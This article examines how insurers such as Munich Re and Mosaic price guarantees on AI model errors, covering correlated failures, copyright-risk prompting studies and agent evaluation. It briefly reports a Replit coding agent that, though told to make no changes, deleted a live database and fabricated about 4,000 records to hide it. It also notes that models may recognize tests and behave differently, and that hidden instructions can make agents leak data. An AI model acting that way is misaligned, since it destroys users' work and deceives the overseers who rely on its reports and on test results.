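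Urosevic reports Berger as saying that standard actuarial assumptions such as the law of large numbers do not hold for risks like AI output errors. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a single model's errors under stable conditions average out much as coin tosses do. Prosiegel's comparison with a portfolio depends on this averaging. Berger's statement makes more sense for a group of policies that share a cause of failure, where a larger portfolio doesn't bring the usual safety.

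### What Munich Re's correlation study measured

Von Gablenz says in the Munich Re interview that his team has "quantified how correlations in algorithms or training data can amplify systemic failures". The relevant study is *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) by Li, Sarna and Lin, two of them at Munich Re and one at the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler. They examined three situations in which different companies' models might make the same mistakes.

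In one case, companies train different kinds of model on the same public data. Li and colleagues trained six types of model to predict Californian house prices, using 16,512 examples for training and 4,128 for testing. The errors of every pair of models were positively correlated. Three of the models (random forest, XGBoost and a generalized additive model) had strongly correlated errors, which they define as a coefficient above 0.7. Li and colleagues also trained seven models on 2,000 images from CIFAR-10 and tested them on 500. Similar types of model again made similar errors, but the errors of logistic regression were only weakly to moderately correlated with those of the rest. They also adapted eight language models to classify the tone of financial news, and found that correlated errors were more widespread among these than among the image models.

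In the next experiment, companies had the same data and type of model but slightly different input variables. Li and colleagues built eight XGBoost models of house prices and left a different variable out of each. All the correlations between models were moderate to strong. They were strongest among four models that lacked minor variables, such as the number of households, but kept location and income, which predict prices best. A vendor can therefore add its own data and still have a model that makes many of the same mistakes as its competitors' models.

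The last situation involves *foundation models*, large pre-trained models that companies adapt to their own tasks. Li and colleagues took eight such models for images and adapted each to four different datasets. Some models did better than others on every dataset. For example, the two VGG models always made fewer errors than the two ResNet models. They repeated this with eight language models and four text datasets. Performance was again correlated across tasks, though less so for sorting news by topic than for judging tone or emotion.

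Li and colleagues show most of their coefficients as shaded grids without values, so an insurer could not copy them into a pricing model. They also did not try to make the models accurate, and they say their conclusions apply only to the models and datasets they tried.

A more serious difficulty is that the portfolio formula requires the correlation between the total losses on different policies, which is not what these correlations measure. In the first two experiments, the models answered the same questions, so their errors are correlated partly because some questions are hard for every model, such as the price of a house that sold for a strange amount. Two insured banks process different payments, and a hard case at one does not create a hard case at the other. The correlation between their total losses could be far below 0.7 in a normal year and close to 1 in a year like 2020.

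The foundation-model experiment shows that a base model that does well on one task tends to do well on others. It does not test whether two products built on the same base model fail at the same time, or what happens to both when the developer changes that model. Von Gablenz's statement therefore goes somewhat beyond the study, which measured correlations between errors and performance but not the combined losses from those errors. The study still gives underwriters good reason to ask what data and base model a client has used.

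### Limits and a mix of models

Bärnreuther said an insurer can do "not too much except to set some limits" about the risk that models fail together. Munich Re insures fraud models only up to a certain total. When it covers copyright infringement by generative models, it also tries to have clients that use different foundation models.

Such a mix protects the insurer if one developer releases a bad update, but it may protect less against weaknesses that all the developers share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one set of multiple-choice tests, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Errors were more closely correlated between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models, even from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors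 of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, though some answers may have been in the training data.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weaker models from one company. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers may overstate diversity and recommends comparing how the models actually behave. Most of this evidence comes from models answering the same questions, so it doesn't show how often claims would coincide. But it suggests that an insurer should not treat policies as independent just because the clients use different providers.

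An insurer that limits its total cover does not need to estimate the correlation. If it caps its exposure to fraud models at €50 million, a new type of attack on those models can cost it no more than that, even if every one of them fails. But the cap has to apply to all the models that could fail together. A cap on fraud models does not limit losses on insured chatbots and document readers that fail because of a faulty update to a foundation model they share with the fraud models. To limit those losses, the insurer needs to record which foundation model each client uses and set a separate cap for each foundation model.

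## Whether the method extends to generative models and agents

Munich Re advertises that any type of model is insurable, including generative ones, though their outputs are harder to check. An insurer can check a fraud model's answers because the bank eventually learns whether a payment was fraudulent, but when a generative model writes a summary or draws a picture, many different outputs could be acceptable. Munich Re insured its first large language model in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and explained its approach in the white paper *Insuring Generative AI*, which Carrier Management dates to mid-February 2024.

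### Reducing generated output to right and wrong answers

In that paper, Munich Re proposes to narrow the problem until the existing method fits. The insurer covers one specified task, because a model that is excellent at one task may be poor at another. The vendor restricts the topics and format of users' questions. Both sides define what counts as a failure, such as a hallucination (a false statement that a model presents as fact). Acceptable answers can vary in wording. A program can turn answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the parties can agree on how close in meaning an answer has to be to an acceptable one.

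Suppose a vendor sells a chatbot that answers questions about appliance warranties. An answer fails if it states a term that isn't in the warranty. The vendor draws 2,000 questions from its customers' records, and human graders find that 30 of the chatbot's answers failed, a rate of 1.5%. The vendor guarantees a monthly failure rate below 3%, and the insurer covers the losses when the rate is higher. The insurer can then price the policy as it would for a fraud model.

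The graders are a new source of error, though. If they wrongly fail 1% of good answers, a chatbot with a true error rate of 0.5% will have a measured error rate of about 1.5%, and two-thirds of the recorded failures will be the graders' mistakes. Claims would have the same problem, because when a vendor and a customer disagree about whether an answer was misleading, there is often no later event, like a cardholder's complaint, to settle the matter.

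The model can also change without the vendor's knowledge, because many generative products run on a foundation model that another company maintains, and users often can't see when or how that company updates it. Munich Re therefore asks for closer monitoring and suggests that a policy could let the insurer pause the cover or change the guaranteed threshold or the price. A pause would protect the insurer but leave customers without a guarantee just when the model had got worse. Such a clause would greatly weaken Berger's promise to pay whatever the cause.

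### Copyright infringement as an example

For insurance purposes, Munich Re wants the parties to agree on a definition of copyright infringement that is narrower than the legal one. For instance, an image could fail if its measured similarity to a protected work exceeds a threshold, a test courts do not use to decide copyright cases. The parties can then generate images from a representative sample of prompts and count the failures. Alternatively, the developer can use a training technique that limits the influence of protected works. The technique compares how likely an output is with and without those works in the training data. If the two probabilities are close, the protected works probably had little influence on the output.

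This gives the insurer a frequency, but not the cost of a lawsuit. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each wilful infringement, and a court may define infringement more broadly or more narrowly than the agreed definition does. Sampling outputs also cannot measure the risk of lawsuits from owners who object to the use of their works in training. According to Munich Re's *Mind the Gap* (2024), such owners brought most of the copyright cases against AI models at the time.

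Von Gablenz told Munich Re that prompting techniques can make generated images less similar to the training data. He cited no paper, but his wording closely matches the findings of *Safer Prompts* (2025), a paper by Reißinger, Li and colleagues that he did not co-write. Two of the researchers work at Munich Re and two at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich.

They tested Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator. They generated an image from each of 5,000 captions in its training data and compared the results with about 12 million training images. They measured similarity with CLIP, a model that represents a picture's content as a list of numbers, and treated a score above 0.85 as a high risk of infringement. Sixty-seven captions produced an image above that score. For each of these, they generated 75 new images from the plain caption and 75 from each of three longer prompts.

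With the plain caption, 2,082 of 5,025 images (41%) exceeded the threshold. Listing what the image must not include reduced the share to 35%, though it had no statistically significant effect on the similarity scores. Asking for something original and non-infringing reduced it to 20%. A numbered list of steps, ending with an instruction to verify the result, reduced it to 10% but produced the least attractive images, according to an automated score. Stable Diffusion 2 cannot really work through steps or check its own picture, so the numbered steps probably helped by diluting the caption with other words.

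Von Gablenz describes this result fairly, but an underwriter could not use 41% or 10% as a failure rate. Reißinger and colleagues chose captions that had already produced copies. In their original sample only 67 of 5,000 captions (1.3%) did so, and they didn't try the longer prompts on the rest. They also searched only about 0.5% of the 2.3 billion images in the training data, so they may have missed some copies. Real users also seldom type captions from a training set.

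Von Gablenz did co-write the follow-up, *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting*. Sarna, Li and von Gablenz (2025) asked three image models to draw 50 comic characters, such as Mario and Batman, and had people judge whether each picture infringed copyright. They combined instructions to be original with two other techniques. Prompt rewriting replaces the character's name with a description, such as "red hat, mustache, blue overalls". In negative prompting, the model makes two predictions at each step of drawing, one for the request and one for the character's name. It multiplies the first by 7.5 and subtracts 6.5 times the second, which pushes the picture away from the character.

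| Share of pictures that infringed | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 3 | PixArt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character's name only | 68% | 78% | 66% |
| Name plus instructions | 6% | 72% | 60% |
| Rewriting and negative prompting | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Rewriting, negative prompting and instructions | 0% | 4% | 4% |

Instructions alone nearly solved the problem on the oldest model and hardly helped on the two newer ones, so an insurer can't assume that a safeguard will still work after an upgrade. The result for Stable Diffusion 2 may also overstate how well the method works, because Sarna and colleagues tried five versions of the instructions on that model and kept the best. The sample of fifty pictures is also small, so even if none of them infringes, the true rate could be nearly 6% at 95% confidence. Negative prompting sometimes avoided infringement by removing the character and leaving only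 a background.

### The case against relying on past losses

An *agent* is an AI system that takes a general instruction, makes a plan and acts on it with little or no human oversight, for example by moving money or changing software. Companies want agents because agents can do many kinds of work, but Munich Re's method requires a single task and a restricted range of inputs. Errors also build up over the steps of a job. If an agent takes 20 steps and gets each one right 99.5% of the time, about one job in ten will contain a mistake unless something corrects it.

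*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) argues that insurers' usual approach of offering limited cover and expanding it as claims data accumulate will not work for agents. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has its own AI insurance product. The co-authors include staff of insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic, though not all of them endorse every claim in the report.

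They point out that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold during a one-year policy. Last year's claims would come from weaker agents doing different work, so a model built on those claims would always be out of date.

Harm seems to be getting less frequent relative to use, which helps insurers. Trout and colleagues estimate that between 2023 and 2025 recorded incidents doubled each year while use grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per use fell by around 80%. They warn that the data are noisy, and they worry more about the worst cases. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025, a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over false statements in AI search results that had allegedly cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts, and families have since brought a growing number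 of wrongful death cases. If incidents per use fall by 80% while the average loss grows tenfold, the expected cost per use doubles.

They also report that three providers supply the foundation models for over 80% of deployments, so a defect at one could cause losses for thousands of policyholders. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* identifies this concentration as the only truly new insurability problem. It cites Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who thinks insurers could absorb a very large loss at one client but can't readily price a provider's mistake that hits many clients together. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude such losses for now, which would leave a serious gap in coverage for a vendor whose product is mostly somebody else's model.

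Attackers create a different problem because they deliberately choose cases that make the model fail, so a representative sample no longer reflects how often it will fail. If one hidden instruction in 10,000 can make an agent send out private data, an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly. Munich Re proposes to simulate many attacks on a model's privacy and use their success rate to estimate how often losses will occur. The insurer would still have to guess how many people will attack and what new attacks they will invent.

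The Geneva Association, a research body for the insurance industry, reached a similar view by a different method. In *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) assessed generative AI against a standard list of conditions that make a risk insurable. The main problems they found were that the maximum and average losses are too large, and that insurers know much less than their clients about how the clients manage the technology. Jia and colleagues expect insurers to be reluctant to offer high coverage limits, as they were in the early days of cyber insurance.

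In their survey of 600 corporate insurance decision-makers in six countries, more than 90% saw a need for cover, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. But firms that had already had serious failures were especially interested, which suggests that an insurer could attract the worst risks. Respondents worried most about cyberattacks, which a guarantee of accuracy doesn't address, and then about liability to third parties, which it covers only in part.

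The disagreement with Munich Re is partly about which losses to insure. Munich Re aims to cover frequent small errors, while Jia and colleagues considered every business risk from generative AI. A chatbot guarantee that pays €50 for each wrong answer does not have a large average loss, but it still has the information problem, which Munich Re's interviews and tests can reduce but not remove.

### What Mosaic agreed to insure

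Press reports had said that the specialty insurer Mosaic considered the outputs of large language models too unpredictable to insure, but in February 2026 Mosaic announced a partnership with aiSure. According to the announcement, which Insurance Edge reprinted, the cover offers AI developers and vendors up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars for financial losses from defined performance failures, expressly including errors and hallucinations by generative models. It leaves outages, data breaches and negligent deployment to existing cyber and technology liability policies. Mosaic underwrites and sells the cover, and von Gablenz said the deal brought aiSure's underwriting expertise "to the reinsurance side".

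Each policy has its own trigger. In The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*, Dennis Bertram, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, says the threshold comes from the guarantee the vendor has given its customer. A vendor might promise that a property valuation will fall within 10% of the sale price, or that an inspection system will catch 95% of defects. According to Business Insurance's *Mosaic teams with Munich Re on AI coverage*, the cover is indemnity-based but "parametric-like". Parametric insurance pays a preset sum when a measurement, such as wind speed, reaches a set level, while indemnity insurance pays for the actual loss. Under Mosaic's policy, a measurement determines whether the insurer pays, and the amount depends on the vendor's obligation to its customer.

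Mosaic's position may have changed less than the announcement suggests. Bertram's examples are all predictive models, and Mosaic needs a record of past predictions and actual outcomes before it offers cover. A company that uses a language model to sort invoices could supply that record, but the vendor of a new, general-purpose assistant probably could not. Mosaic could therefore accept generative models in principle and still reject most of them.

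### What underwriting requires of an AI evaluation

Trout and colleagues agree with Munich Re more than their criticism implies. Insurers lack claims data, so Trout and colleagues want them to use the results of performance evaluations in pricing instead. Berger makes much the same case for test data. Trout and colleagues object to relying on past losses, but not to measurement. Under either approach, the insurer needs more from an evaluation than a benchmark score.

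Extending the method to generative models and agents requires a definition of failure that covers the losses people will claim for. Trout and colleagues describe a coding agent from the company Replit that had been told not to make any changes. It deleted a live database and invented about 4,000 records to cover this up. Nobody would have put that on a list of likely errors. A broad definition, such as any action against instructions, would include it but lead to disputes about what the instructions meant.

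The test cases also have to resemble actual use. Developers have found that generative models sometimes recognize a test, which fraud models never did, and a model that recognizes one may behave differently. Its rate of ordinary factual errors may not change. But if its behavior does change, test cases and real cases are no longer exchangeable, and a conformal estimate loses its guarantee even when the questions are identical. Records of real use, like those Mosaic asks for, are better evidence, though a new product has none.

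The number of test cases matters most for rare disasters. Suppose an agent does a million jobs a year. One job in 100 contains a small error that costs €10, and one in a million ends in a disaster that costs €5 million. On average, the small errors cost €100,000 a year and the disasters €5 million. A test of 10,000 jobs will measure the rate of small errors to within about 0.2 percentage points, but it has only a 1% chance of including a disaster. If it includes none, the disaster rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, or 300 a year. Conformal prediction would give an estimate of 1 in 10,001, or about 100 a year, and neither figure is useful for setting a premium.

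Lowering the upper limit to one in a million would take about 3 million jobs without a disaster. Testers can instead search for disasters on purpose (red teaming), which Trout and colleagues also recommend. They may well find one that a random sample would miss, and the insurer can then demand a repair or refuse cover. But a deliberate search doesn't show how often the failure will happen in use, so it doesn't help the insurer much in setting a price.

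The insurer needs new test results after each significant update. If a human grader costs €5 per answer, the warranty chatbot's vendor can repeat its test of 2,000 answers for €10,000, which many companies could afford several times a year. Grading 3 million jobs at that price would cost €15 million, as much as Mosaic's highest limit, and the next update could make the results obsolete.

Finally, it helps if the tester loses money when the test is wrong. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 firms in the UK offer to assess AI systems, and say that the national body has accredited few if any of them. A firm that gets a test wrong risks its reputation, while an insurer also pays claims. This advantage applies only to losses that the policy covers. An insurer with a €15 million limit loses no more from a €1 billion failure than from a €15 million one. It may also accept weak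 evidence to win business, and Trout and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom if reinsurers tolerate this.

### Whether an insured system is a safe one

Munich Re charges more for less stable models, so a policy shows only that the company found a price and limits it could accept, though a customer might reasonably take it as a sign that the product is good. Someone comparing two insured chatbots would learn more from the guaranteed error rate, the payout and the premium, but the vendor may not disclose the premium. The guarantee also may not cover everyone the system can hurt. For example, a bank may recover its losses from a faulty lending model while the applicants it wrongly refused get nothing.

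Insurance can still make a technology safer if insurers act on what they learn. Trout and colleagues' best example is anesthesia in the United States, where malpractice insurers and doctors pooled claims records and studied what had gone wrong. Doctors who adopted the resulting practices paid premiums 15% to 25% lower. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and many observers give the project much of the credit. The insurers had to share their data, which companies competing to sell a new kind of policy have little reason to do.

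Anesthetic accidents also happen one patient at a time, so the records grew quickly and no single case could ruin an insurer. Trout and colleagues do not expect the private market to cover AI disasters that cost more than about $50 billion, such as an attack with an engineered disease. They think governments would have to bear most of the cost.
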